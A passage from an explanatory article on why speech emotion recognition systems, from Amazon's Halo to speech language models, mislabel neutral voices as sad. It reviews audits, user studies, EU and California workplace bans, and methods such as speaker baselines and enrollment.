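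Most of the errors went the other way, with all four models labeling 44% to 75% of the sad clips neutral. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the neutral wording, which seems to pull the answers toward "neutral" regardless of the voice. Relying on words can therefore keep a model from labeling Paul sad when he reads out a schedule change. It may also be one reason GPT-4o-audio-preview labeled so few flat voices sad when people read prepared sentences.

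An 11% error rate would still be a problem in everyday use. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labeled 39% of the sad clips. If 90% of clips are neutral and 3% are sad, as in the earlier example, and no other emotion gets the label, the precision for "sad" would be:

0.39 × 0.03 / (0.39 × 0.03 + 0.11 × 0.90) = 0.106

About one in nine "sad" labels would be correct. This figure describes a 2025 Google system on acted speech, and Google has since released newer models.

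The results for calm speech are more worrying for people with relaxed voices. Both Gemini models labeled about a quarter of the calm clips sad, even though the clips come from RAVDESS, where "calm" was designed to sound slightly pleasant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro also received the neutral transcript, the share of clips it wrongly labeled sad fell from 11% to 8% for neutral speech but rose from 26% to 34% for calm speech.

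Chen and colleagues didn't pair sad words with a neutral voice, the combination in "I missed the train again". Corrêa and colleagues did, but their published results for neutral voices pool sad words with angry and happy ones. A direct test could use their existing clips to compare how often each model labels the neutral voice "sad" when that voice reads sad sentences and when it reads neutral ones. The difference would show how much of the false sadness comes from the words.

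## Why users find the labels wrong

Researchers check an emotion label against what other people hear in the recording, while users check it against how they felt or meant to sound, so the two groups can disagree about whether the label is right.

### The Amazon Halo

The best-documented consumer case is the Halo, a fitness band with a microphone, which Amazon sold from December 2020 to April 2023. Its Tone feature told wearers how they sounded to others. Wearers first read six phrases aloud so that the software could pick out their voice. During the day, it looked for moments that departed from their neutral tone and rated each one on two scales, positive to negative and low to high energy, which are close to valence and arousal. It then converted the ratings into adjectives, so a negative, low-energy moment might be labeled "discouraged".

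Geoffrey Fowler and Heather Kelly of the Washington Post each wore Amazon's health band for weeks and described the results in *Amazon's new health band is the most invasive tech we've ever tested* (2020). The software's three most common adjectives for both of them were "focused", "interested" and "knowledgeable". Its most common negative word was "sad" for Fowler and "dismissive" for Kelly. They thought the software followed the ups and downs of their voices but regularly misread the situation.

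The review ranks the words without giving counts, so "sad" may still have been rare. It also doesn't report whether Fowler felt sad at those moments, which came during a winter of pandemic isolation. He would have had trouble checking, because the app showed the time of each moment but no transcript. A wearer who saw "overwhelmed" couldn't easily tell whether it referred to a broken glass or a chat about coffee.

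Android Central's *Amazon Halo review*, by contrast, credited the band with "remarkable accuracy" in telling whether a wearer had sounded irritated, happy or sad. Both reviewers checked the labels only against their own impressions.

### An audit with actors' voices

In a controlled test for *Gender Biases in Tone Analysis*, Yeung, Iqbal and colleagues (2023) played 384 acted clips from RAVDESS, half by women and half by men, to a Halo eight inches from the loudspeaker. They played each clip five times, and the app returned three adjectives per play, 5,760 in all.

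The Halo analyzed only its owner's voice, so the researchers had to register each actor as the owner. They cloned the actor's voice with speech software and had the clone read Amazon's six phrases. They then used a published word list to rate each adjective as positive, neutral or negative.

| Share of adjectives | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All positive words | 48.9% | 76.0% |
| All negative words | 39.9% | 15.2% |
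| "Confident" | 17.4% | 26.1% |
| "Knowledgeable" | 8.3% | 18.4% |
| "Stern" | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| "Stubborn" | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The women and men spoke the same sentences with the same intended emotions, yet the women received negative words 2.6 times as often. This fits what Fowler and Kelly noticed, although they cautioned that two people couldn't establish a gender bias.

The audit doesn't show that the women's labels were wrong, because the men's may have been too flattering. Half of the clips portrayed sadness, anger, fear or disgust, so a device that followed the acting should have produced many negative words for everyone. When men acted disgusted, half of the adjectives were "confident" or "knowledgeable", and "disgusted" never appeared. For women acting disgusted, it appeared five times in 360. Yeung and colleagues didn't ask listeners to judge the clips, so they couldn't tell whether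 people would also have heard the women as more negative.

"Sad" ranked below a word that appeared only 11 times, so it made up less than 0.2% of the adjectives. Even if every "sad" had described a neutral clip, the word would have appeared in fewer than 5% of the 240 times the researchers played one. "Discouraged", which has a similar meaning, appeared no more than 26 times in the whole test.

Odyssey, by contrast, labeled most of the read sentences in the Speech Accessibility Project sad. One likely reason for the difference is that the Halo had other words for a quiet voice, such as "calm", "relaxed", "restrained" or "focused". Another is that the audit used trained actors, and the Halo might have done worse on naturally flat voices. The test does not support the idea that the Halo often mistook neutral speech for sad speech. The Halo more often gave other unflattering labels, mainly to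 women.

The Halo also responded to words. In a preliminary test, the researchers had two synthetic voices say "I am feeling really [emotion] today". With "normal", "typical" or "ordinary" in the gap, the Halo labeled both voices focused, knowledgeable and confident. Of the 122 emotion words they then tried, about 20% changed the output. "Happy" produced "affectionate", "caring" and "proud", and "sad" produced "discouraged", "sad" and "uncomfortable". A wearer who mentioned sadness in an even voice could therefore get a "sad" label for his tone. But most emotion words had no effect, so the Halo relied on words much less than the speech language models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

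The Halo could also give different adjectives each time the same recording was played, so the researchers played each clip five times. Human listeners vary too, but a wearer saw only one set of words and could not know that another play might have produced a different set.

### Speakers who aimed at an emotion

The audit involved no users. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) had 24 native Danish speakers use a working system and then interviewed them. Twelve were teenagers and 12 were aged 55 to 82. Each person said "It is time to get ready" in English and Danish, trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. The system ran the model that Wagner and colleagues trained on English podcasts.

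The task worked like a target game. The screen showed a map with valence on one axis and arousal on the other, and a marked point for each emotion. After each attempt, the app displayed where the model had placed the voice. The score was the straight-line distance between the two points:

distance = √((V − V_target)² + (A − A_target)²)

In a pilot study, the targets, with valence first, were (0.4, 0.3) for happy, (−0.3, 0.4) for angry, (−0.4, −0.3) for sad and (0.2, −0.6) for calm. The table shows the average distances in the main study. The last column shows the average distance for a model that ignored the voice and always answered with the center, (0, 0), assuming the targets were the same as in the pilot.

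| Target | English | Danish | Always answering "center" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Angry | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Calm | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Sad | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Borre and colleagues found no significant differences between the age groups or the languages, which they take as a sign that the model is fairly robust. With 12 people per group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference. There may also have been little accuracy for age or language to reduce, since the last column shows that for happy and angry speech the model came no closer to the target on average than a system whose output did not depend on the speaker.

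The model's readings were closest to the target for sad speech, for both age groups in both languages. The participants may have been good at sounding sad, but a model whose readings clustered slightly toward the sad side would give a similar result. If it placed every clip at (−0.05, −0.10), the distances from the targets would be 0.60 for happy, 0.56 for angry, 0.56 for calm and 0.40 for sad. Distance is also a crude score, since a reading can be on the correct side of both axes and still be far from the target.

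Participants were about evenly split on whether the system had represented their emotions correctly. One teenager tried to sound happy, "but it thought I was sad". When the same teenager raised their voice to sound angry, the system labeled the speech "sad or calm". Another participant found that the system recognized energy well but confused calm with sad, as one would expect from software that measures arousal better than valence.

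Most participants said that happy or calm was the easiest emotion to convey, often because they felt that way at the time. But happy was one of the hardest according to the model's scores. No listeners judged the recordings, so either the participants or the model could be right. The teenager may have sounded less happy than intended, as people who aren't actors often do when told to perform an emotion. One participant, who had acting experience, scored better than everyone else on all four emotions.

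The clearest false readings of sadness came from silence. When a participant hesitated and the microphone picked up no speech, the model's output fell in the sad quarter of the map. Borre and colleagues don't explain why, but the model's volume rescaling may have amplified faint room noise until it was as loud as speech. Whatever the cause, an app that doesn't first check whether anyone is talking could label a person sad for pausing to think.

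Eleven of the 24 participants spontaneously described emotions as mixtures, such as calm and sad or happy and angry. A single-emotion label will seem wrong to someone who feels two at once, even if it names one of them.

### What a "sad" label claims

When the app labels Paul sad for reading "The meeting has moved to Thursday", "sad" could refer to the emotion he feels, the emotion he expresses or the emotion listeners perceive, and who can best judge the label may depend on which is meant.

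| What "sad" could mean | Who can best show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Paul feels sad | Paul |
| Paul was trying to sound sad | Paul |
| Paul sounds sad to other people | A panel of listeners |

Paul normally has the first meaning in mind when he objects, and he knows more about his feelings than anyone else does.

The app's training supports only the third meaning. Paul is a poor judge of how he sounds, since he already knows what he felt and intended. The app can be right that he sounds sad even when he correctly says he isn't.

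Companies don't always make clear whether they claim to label how people sound or how they feel. Amazon introduced Tone as a way for customers to learn "how they may sound to others", according to EPIC's *Amazon Claims 'Halo' Device Will Monitor User's Voice for 'Emotional Well-Being'* (2020), a notice from a privacy group. Amazon's medical officer, Maulik Majmudar, told Fowler and Kelly that it deliberately avoided interpreting a person's emotional state. But Information Age's *Amazon can now track your emotions* told readers that the band could detect how happy they were. A wearer who saw only the word "sad" in the app could easily make the same mistake.

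The label could be worded more clearly as "Three in five people would probably say this clip sounds sad." Paul could test this claim by playing the clip to some friends, and it would be easier for him to accept because it doesn't contradict what he knows about himself.

### When a label could be useful

Majmudar gave the best argument for such labels. He said that most people don't know how they sound to others or how this affects their relationships. He used Tone himself while working from home with three young children, to check that he wasn't taking his stress out on his family.

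Some users' experience supports him. Kelly didn't dispute that she might have sounded "dismissive" or "condescending", especially with her children. One of the older Danish participants said that people react strongly to a sharp tone even when the speaker is only stressed. People with Parkinson's might likewise want to know that strangers can hear them as cold or withdrawn. In these cases, a label can be useful because it differs from what the speaker feels.

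This argument works only if listeners would agree with the machine, but trained graders disagreed with most of Odyssey's "sad" labels on phone calls. If Paul's listeners also hear a neutral voice, the label is wrong about both his feelings and how he comes across. He might then try to sound livelier to fix a problem nobody else had noticed. Yeung and colleagues raise this risk for Halo users, along with distress and lost confidence, but they didn't study how users reacted.

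Amazon said it had spent years having people categorize voice recordings, so it probably trained Tone on perceived emotion. Its labels still may not have matched what people heard in a new voice. Odyssey also learned from listeners' votes.

Whether a label is right also depends on who is listening. The raters behind most training labels are strangers who hear a few seconds of speech, while Paul's colleagues hear him every day and know that he always talks this way. A label could correctly predict how he sounds to strangers but not to his colleagues, so it would be more useful to him before a job interview than before a team meeting.

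In NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, Edward Kang, a media scholar at New York University, rejects emotion recognition as a whole. He argues that scientists have no agreed definition of emotion, and that training datasets present the beliefs of a few designers and actors as facts. He would leave the technology out of consumer products, or at most offer it as an optional feature for fun.

His objection is strongest against software marketed as detecting feelings. A company can ask ten people how a clip sounds without first deciding what an emotion is. But those people may disagree, and users can't see this when the app displays only one word.

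### Scores at work

A Halo wearer could ignore the label or take off the band, but call-center workers often can't avoid such scores, which can affect their pay.

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-center workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the workers were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis that scores how positive or negative a call is. The representatives said that scores linked to sentiment could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

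Some workers reported that their performance scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers usually told them that the software analyzed only the technical content of the conversation. Many representatives suspected that it also analyzed tone, which could put neurodivergent workers or workers with certain accents at a disadvantage.

These suspicions are plausible but untested. Pannini and Benassi collected workers' reports and didn't examine the software, so the drops could have come from the words, the voice or a real change in the work. None of the complaints they describe involves a "sad" label. A naturally flat voice could well lower a worker's score if the software does analyze tone, but nobody outside the companies can check. Unlike Paul, who sees the word "sad" and can dispute it, these workers see a number and don't know what it measures.

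Being able to challenge a score seemed to matter a great deal. Workers felt less negative about the software in call centers where they could ask a manager to review a call with a low score. In others, a review was hard to get, and many managers didn't understand how the scores worked. Seven of the Danish participants similarly said that emotion recognition should assist human specialists and not make decisions by itself. A manager's review is only useful if the manager listens to the call, because the score alone provides no new evidence.

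There is less evidence from people who use voice assistants. The 2026 experiments on frustration and hesitation used synthetic voices and simulated users, so they show how assistants misread tone but not how real users respond.

### The law on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its other rules, but kept this ban (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same maximum for the newest bans, which took effect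 on 2 December 2026.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains the reasoning behind the ban on emotion recognition at work. The Act's preamble cites the unequal power between employers and workers and doubts about the science, including limited reliability and results that don't carry over well between groups or situations. It counts sadness as an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The European Commission's guidelines treat an "attitude" as an emotion, so a company can't avoid the ban by saying it measures attitudes.

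The ban covers some uses of a system and not others:

| Use | Status under the ban |
|---|---|
| A call center tracks its employees' emotions by voice | Banned |
| An employer analyzes job applicants' emotions by voice | Banned |
| An employer monitors staff for stress or burnout | Banned, because general well-being doesn't count as a medical reason |
| A call center tracks its customers' emotions by voice | Allowed |
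| An online language course detects learners' emotions | Allowed |
| Software infers emotions from written text | Allowed |

The first example also appears in *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The customer and language-course examples come from CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The guidelines also let employees use such tools for their own training if nobody shares the results with the HR staff responsible for them, according to Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

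The ban leaves a large gap because it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes voice data, and not those inferred from text. An employer that transcribes calls and scores the transcripts may be within the law, although the workers would experience much the same thing. The rule is less clear for a speech language model, which takes in the voice but may base its answer mostly on the words. The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban covers products in which emotion recognition is a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also reports the mood.

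The ban doesn't affect an app that Paul uses at home. Emotion recognition that remains legal counts as high-risk under the Act, but the duties for such systems won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul Weiss. App makers will then have to state how accurate their systems are. Accuracy figures usually measure agreement with listeners' labels, so a high figure wouldn't show how often the app is right about Paul's feelings.

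Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have required companies that use emotion recognition on people to tell them so. The rules still apply on their original schedule, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A bank's customer should therefore learn that software is analyzing her voice, though she may not see the label or have a chance to correct it.

Before the AI Act, regulators used data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several rules by using AI to analyze the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop the emotion analysis.

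California has passed a similar workplace ban, AB 1883. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict employees' emotional states, with penalties of up to $500 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*). The law counts tools that collect employees' communications as surveillance tools, so it may also cover the transcripts that the EU ban leaves out. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026, *欧盟拟立法限制AI处理员工脑数据，防范职场脑力监控*).

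Britain has no law specific to AI, so whether its call-center workers can contest a score depends largely on their employer.

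## Adjusting for the individual speaker

Paul's colleagues don't hear sadness in his voice because they know how he normally talks. Software can use some of the same information by comparing each recording with his speaker baseline, meaning how he sounds when speaking neutrally. For a simple measurement such as average pitch, the comparison takes one line of arithmetic, but getting a neutral baseline is harder.

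### Comparing Paul with himself

The usual way to compare a measurement x with some reference speech is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the reference speech and σ is its standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations between the measurement and the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that men's neutral pitch averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz. Paul speaks at 95 Hz, so his z is (95 − 120) / 20 = −1.25, and his pitch is lower than that of about nine men in ten. If the reference is his own neutral speech, which averages 95 Hz, his z is 0.

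The table repeats the calculation for a sad and an angry Paul, using the average pitch shifts that Geng and colleagues measured.

| Paul's state | Average pitch | z against other men | z against his own neutral speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95 Hz | −1.25 | 0 |
| Sad | 97 Hz | −1.15 | +0.2 |
| Angry | 125 Hz | +0.25 | +3.0 |

Paul's average pitch seems low for a man when he is neutral and ordinary when he is angry. When his pitch is compared with the rest of his own speech instead, his anger stands out and his neutral speech no longer looks low. His sad speech also looks neutral, because sadness barely changed average pitch in those recordings. The adjustment removes one reason for labeling Paul sad, but it won't help a system detect his sadness.

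The same formula works for flatness, which had a clearer link with false "sad" labels in tests by Narain and colleagues. The men Hallur and colleagues studied typically varied their pitch by 15 Hz. If Paul usually varies his by 9 Hz, a general reference makes his usual speech look flat, while a personal one gives 9 Hz a score of zero.

*Iterative Feature Normalization Scheme for Automatic Emotion Detection from Speech* (Busso, Mariooryad and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a diagram in which one speaker's neutral recordings overlap another speaker's sad ones. The paper proposes computing the mean and standard deviation from each person's neutral speech alone, then using them to normalize everything that person says. This aligns neutral speech across speakers but keeps the differences between each person's moods.

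Recent work still adjusts for the speaker. *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (2026) prompts ChatGPT to write short descriptions of a speaker's tone and to judge pitch and loudness against that speaker's own low, average and high values.

A personal baseline also changes what a system estimates. A system that adjusts for Paul could agree less often with the strangers who label training clips and more often with his colleagues. Its benchmark score might then fall even though its labels became more useful to him.

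### Getting a neutral baseline

For a personal device, Busso and colleagues consider it reasonable to record a few seconds of the owner's neutral speech in advance. But this works only if the speech is neutral. If Paul sets up the app in the week of a funeral, his sad voice becomes the baseline. The app may later classify his ordinary voice as cheerful, and the next time he is sad it will classify him as neutral.

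The opposite mistake, recording a sample livelier than his usual speech, would bring back the error Paul complained about. Many people speak up when they know they are being recorded. If Paul records his sample at 110 Hz, his ordinary 95 Hz gives a z of (95 − 110) / 10 = −1.5, further below zero than the −1.25 he got from the general reference.

The finding in the title of *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) suggests that a long period of low mood may distort the baseline less than one would expect. If that finding holds generally, a baseline recorded during a depression would still mostly capture the person's own voice, but the voice would also offer little evidence of the depression.

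A system has no baseline for a new user. *Real-time Speech Emotion Recognition Based on Syllable-Level Feature Extraction* (2022) reports that accuracy falls by up to 30% when a system doesn't know the average for a new speaker or setting. Normalizing for each speaker gave the best results in that study, though the paper calls them inconclusive.

### Finding the neutral speech automatically

The classic method for handling a missing baseline is iterative feature normalization, introduced in *Iterative Feature Normalization for Emotional Speech Detection* (Busso, Metallinou and Narayanan, 2011). The software starts with a general reference and sorts a speaker's clips into neutral and emotional. It then computes a new reference from the clips labeled neutral, adjusts all the clips and sorts them again. It repeats these steps until the labels hardly change.

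Suppose Paul's neutral clips are spread evenly between 80 and 110 Hz, and a crude detector labels a clip neutral if it is within 20 Hz of the reference.

| Pass | Reference | Clips called neutral | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 Hz | 100 to 110 Hz | 105 Hz |
| 2 | 105 Hz | 85 to 110 Hz | 97.5 Hz |
| 3 | 97.5 Hz | 80 to 110 Hz | 95 Hz |

After three passes the software has found his true average without anyone telling it which clips were neutral.

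The 2011 experiment used three collections of acted speech and classified each clip only as neutral or emotional, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers adjusted pitch in different ways and tried two classifiers. One measured how closely a clip's pitch matched models of neutral speech built from a separate collection, and the other used the pitch statistics directly.

| Adjustment | Accuracy, neutral-speech models | Accuracy, direct pitch statistics |
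|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Each speaker's average over all their speech | 65.8% | 72.1% |
| Iterative | 75.6% | 73.3% |
| Each speaker's true neutral clips | 78.1% | 74.6% |

Averaging over all of a person's speech needs no labels, but it did not help the first classifier. It can also make neutral speech look sad. If half of Paul's recorded calls are angry, at 125 Hz, his overall average rises to 110 Hz and his standard deviation to about 18 Hz. His neutral voice then looks low, with a z of −0.83, because he is often angry.

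When the researchers started the iterative method from the correct baseline, sorting errors moved the estimate off it, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.5%. The method also needs the first pass to find some neutral speech. Odyssey labeled only 2% of the more monopitch speakers' sentences neutral, so a detector like that would leave almost no speech for estimating a baseline. The 2011 version guards against this by keeping at least 20% of each person's clips, choosing those that look most neutral. The method also can't distinguish a man whose voice is naturally low from one who has been sad in every recording.

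In 2013 Busso and colleagues tried the method with 172 acoustic features selected from more than 4,000. The gain was small on IEMOCAP, where every approach scored between about 64% and 68%. It was much larger on 837 clips of one celebrity's interviews and talks, which came from a video-sharing site and were rated by six students. Without adjustment, a system trained on IEMOCAP got only 18.2% of these clips right.

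That figure means the system labeled about 152 of the 837 clips correctly, and 727 of the clips were neutral. Even if every clip it got right was neutral, it labeled at least 575 neutral clips, or 79%, emotional. Normalizing with the celebrity's true neutral clips raised accuracy to roughly 74%, and the iterative method came close to that. A system that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87% but detected no emotion. The task had only two labels, neutral and emotional, so we can't tell from the results how many of the false alarms would have been "sad".

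### Accuracy differs between speakers

Pre-trained speech models learn from thousands of voices, so they could have made personal baselines unnecessary. Wagner and colleagues found that these models did even out the differences between women and men. Averaged over three datasets, the gap between women and men in the concordance correlation coefficient was between 0.007 and 0.029.

The researchers scored the models separately on each of the 19 podcast speakers with more than 200 test clips. For each of arousal, valence and dominance, every model did poorly on at least one speaker. The best model did about equally well on most speakers, but was much worse at predicting valence for one.

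A low concordance score for one speaker can mean that the model tracks their moods poorly, or that it rates them consistently too low or too high. Suppose the model's valence ratings correlate with listeners' at 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The concordance correlation coefficient is 0.6 if there is no offset, but it drops to 0.36 if the model rates this speaker 0.8 points too low on average. A personal baseline could correct the offset but not the poor tracking, and the published scores don't separate the two.

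Apple researchers tested more speakers in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, using systems trained on the spread of raters' opinions. Their Whisper-based system had an average recall of 68% over six emotions on the podcast test set, but its recall exceeded 50% for only 39% of the speakers and 75% for only 5%. Some of the variation is probably noise, since a speaker may have very few clips of a rare emotion. Recall exceeded 75% for 7.1% of men and 2.7% of women, a gap the researchers link to a training set with more male speech.

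Training on the spread of raters' opinions therefore didn't make the system reliable for everyone. Adjusting for the speaker also doesn't remove bias in the ratings. Chien and Lee (2024) found in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* that individual raters' biases persist in the labels alongside gender bias.

### Enrolling the speaker

A pre-trained network does not represent pitch as a single number, so a speaker's baseline cannot be subtracted from it. Newer systems instead take a sample of the speaker's voice as an extra input, a step called enrollment. In *Exploring speaker enrolment for few-shot personalisation in emotional vocalisation prediction* (2022), one network processes the clip to be labeled, and a second processes the enrollment clip and uses its output to adjust the first. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), a system that animates digital faces from speech, joins a neutral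 recording to the new clip with two seconds of silence between them. One neutral recording improved recognition noticeably, and further training on the speaker's own labeled clips improved it more.

The best figures come from Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They recorded 800 Japanese speakers, who each read 50 sentences in each of seven emotions. The wording was unrelated to the emotion, so the systems had to rely on the voice. The test covered 79 speakers who were not in the training data.

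One of their systems is a speech language model that receives a few labeled clips of the speaker before the clip it has to judge. They compared it with ordinary classifiers, including the enrollment method from *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2024). That method uses one clip for each emotion.

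| System | Clips from the speaker | Average accuracy | Lowest speaker | Highest speaker | Standard deviation between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | None | 55.0% | 28.9% | 85.4% | 11.4 |
| Classifier | One neutral | 59.5% | 34.6% | 84.6% | 10.8 |
| Classifier | One per emotion | 62.6% | 34.6% | 86.6% | 10.9 |
| Speech language model | None | 66.4% | 37.4% | 90.0% | 11.3 |
| Speech language model | One, any emotion | 69.8% | 41.1% | 91.1% | 9.9 |
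| Speech language model | One per emotion | 75.7% | 47.1% | 95.7% | 9.8 |

Enrollment helped the worst-served speakers, but it helped the others almost as much, so people who were hard to read remained much harder to read than the rest. With seven enrollment clips, the language model's lowest speaker score rose by about ten points and its highest by about six, leaving a gap of 49 points.

Neutral clips alone, which are the easiest to collect, gave a small gain. One clip raised the language model's average to 69.0%, three raised it to 70.0%, and a fourth added nothing. Clips of several emotions worked better, presumably because they show how a person's voice changes as well as how it sounds when neutral. But few people will act out emotions such as disgust to set up an app, and Borre and colleagues' volunteers had trouble sounding happy on request.

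The training has to match the enrollment that users will provide. A version that Ihori and colleagues trained only with full sets of seven clips scored 51.6% when given one neutral clip, far below the other version's score with no clips.

The speakers were volunteers who performed emotions as clearly as they could into a headset in a quiet room. Ihori and colleagues report accuracy across all seven emotions, but not how many neutral clips were labeled sad. A neutral sample of the speaker's voice should reduce that error in particular, but we can't confirm this from the overall accuracy.

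### Training a system to ignore whose voice it is

Developers can also train the network to ignore speaker traits unrelated to emotion, which requires nothing from the user. *Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) did this with HuBERT. A simple classifier could identify the speaker from HuBERT's vectors with 60.7% accuracy before the training and with lower accuracy afterwards. Emotion recognition on unfamiliar speakers beat the previous best result by 2.3 points. Ihori and colleagues object that forcing everyone into a common pattern may hurt the people who differ most from it.

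*CO-VADA* changes the training data instead. The method targets accidental links between voices and emotions, such as a corpus in which most of the sad clips come from women. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier briefly, since early training tends to pick up the easiest patterns, including accidental ones.
2. Within each emotion, split the clips into the half that the classifier finds easy and the half that it finds hard.
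3. Pair easy clips with hard ones, and use voice-conversion software to give each easy clip the voice from its partner. The converted clip keeps its emotion label.
4. Add the converted clips to the training data and train a new classifier.

To test the method, the researchers skewed the training data. One training set from CREMA-D had 1,080 neutral clips from men and 54 from women, but 2 sad clips from men and 58 from women. A network could do well on this set by learning that men are neutral and women are sad. The test data kept its original mix.

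In the table, the recall gap is the typical difference between women and men in how often the system recognized an emotion. The label gap is how much one sex's rate of receiving a label differed from the overall rate. Both are in percentage points.

| Training data | Macro-F1 | Recall gap | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.651 | 27.8 | 10.3 |
| Skewed, plus voice conversion of random pairs | 0.652 | 24.0 | 8.8 |
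| Skewed, plus *CO-VADA* | 0.653 | 23.3 | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement came from voice conversion itself, and choosing the pairs carefully added little. For "sad" alone, the label gap fell from 11.4 to 9.0 points. This gap is the experiment's closest measure of false sadness, but it counts every "sad" label, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how many neutral clips were labeled "sad" before or after conversion.

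Voice conversion may also help Paul less than it helped the women in that test. It mainly changes the sound of the voice and tends to keep the melody of the original recording, so it could teach a system that a deep voice isn't a sign of sadness, but probably not that some people habitually speak in a flat tone.

### Showing the user an uncertain answer

Even a well-adjusted system will often produce uncertain results, and the display can show or hide that uncertainty. The options below use the invented scores from Paul's first clip, 47% for sad and 39% for neutral.

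| Display | What Paul sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "Sad" | Hides how close neutral came |
| Distribution | "Sad 47%, neutral 39%, other 14%" | Misleads if the percentages are badly calibrated |
| No label when confidence is low | "No clear emotion" | Lets confident mistakes through |
| "Sounds" in place of "is" | "Sounds sad" | Still wrong if listeners hear a neutral voice |
| Comparison with his baseline | "A little flatter than you usually sound" | Needs a sound baseline |
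| Correction | "Sad. Is that right?" | Gives the user extra work |

Some evidence supports showing a distribution instead of a single word. In the Apple researchers' study of label variance, the system ranked neutral first and sad second for most sad clips, so a ranked list would show the right answer but a one-word display would hide it. Counting an answer as correct if it was among the top two raised the share of podcast speakers with recall above 75% from 5% to 23%, and counting the top three raised it to 37%. Part of that rise is automatic, because even a random system would be right half the time with three guesses out of six. These scores measure the model's performance and don't show whether people understand a distribution better than a word.

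Withholding the label makes sense for clips that human listeners disagree about, like the "no agreement" clips in MSP-Podcast. A rule such as "show a label only above 60%" would have withheld Paul's label. It wouldn't help a speaker with Parkinson's whom a system scores as 95% sad. Correcting for the base rate would lower that score somewhat, but only a baseline for that speaker addresses the cause.

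Changing "is" to "sounds" is easy and matches the training labels, which record how a voice sounds. Comparing Paul's voice with his baseline goes further, because it describes only the voice and leaves it to Paul, who knows how he feels, to say whether he is tired, bored or sad.

Corrections can improve the baseline as well as the label. Each time Paul changes "sad" to "neutral", the app gains a clip of his neutral speech. It can blend those clips with the general reference:

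μ = (k × 120 + n × 95) / (k + n)

n is the number of corrected clips, and k is the weight given to the general average, measured in clips. With k = 5, the reference falls from 120 Hz to 107.5 Hz after five corrections and to 100 Hz after twenty. If σ stays at 20 Hz, Paul's z moves from −1.25 to −0.63 and then to −0.25.

The experiment by Ihori and colleagues partly tests this idea, because corrected clips are labeled examples of the speaker's voice. Someone who only corrects false "sad" labels supplies only neutral examples, which brought the small gain. Someone who also confirms correct labels supplies the more useful mixture. However, the experiment's labels recorded the emotion the speaker was performing, while Paul's would record how he felt. If he taps "neutral" on days when he is sad and would rather not say so, the app will learn his sad voice as his normal one.
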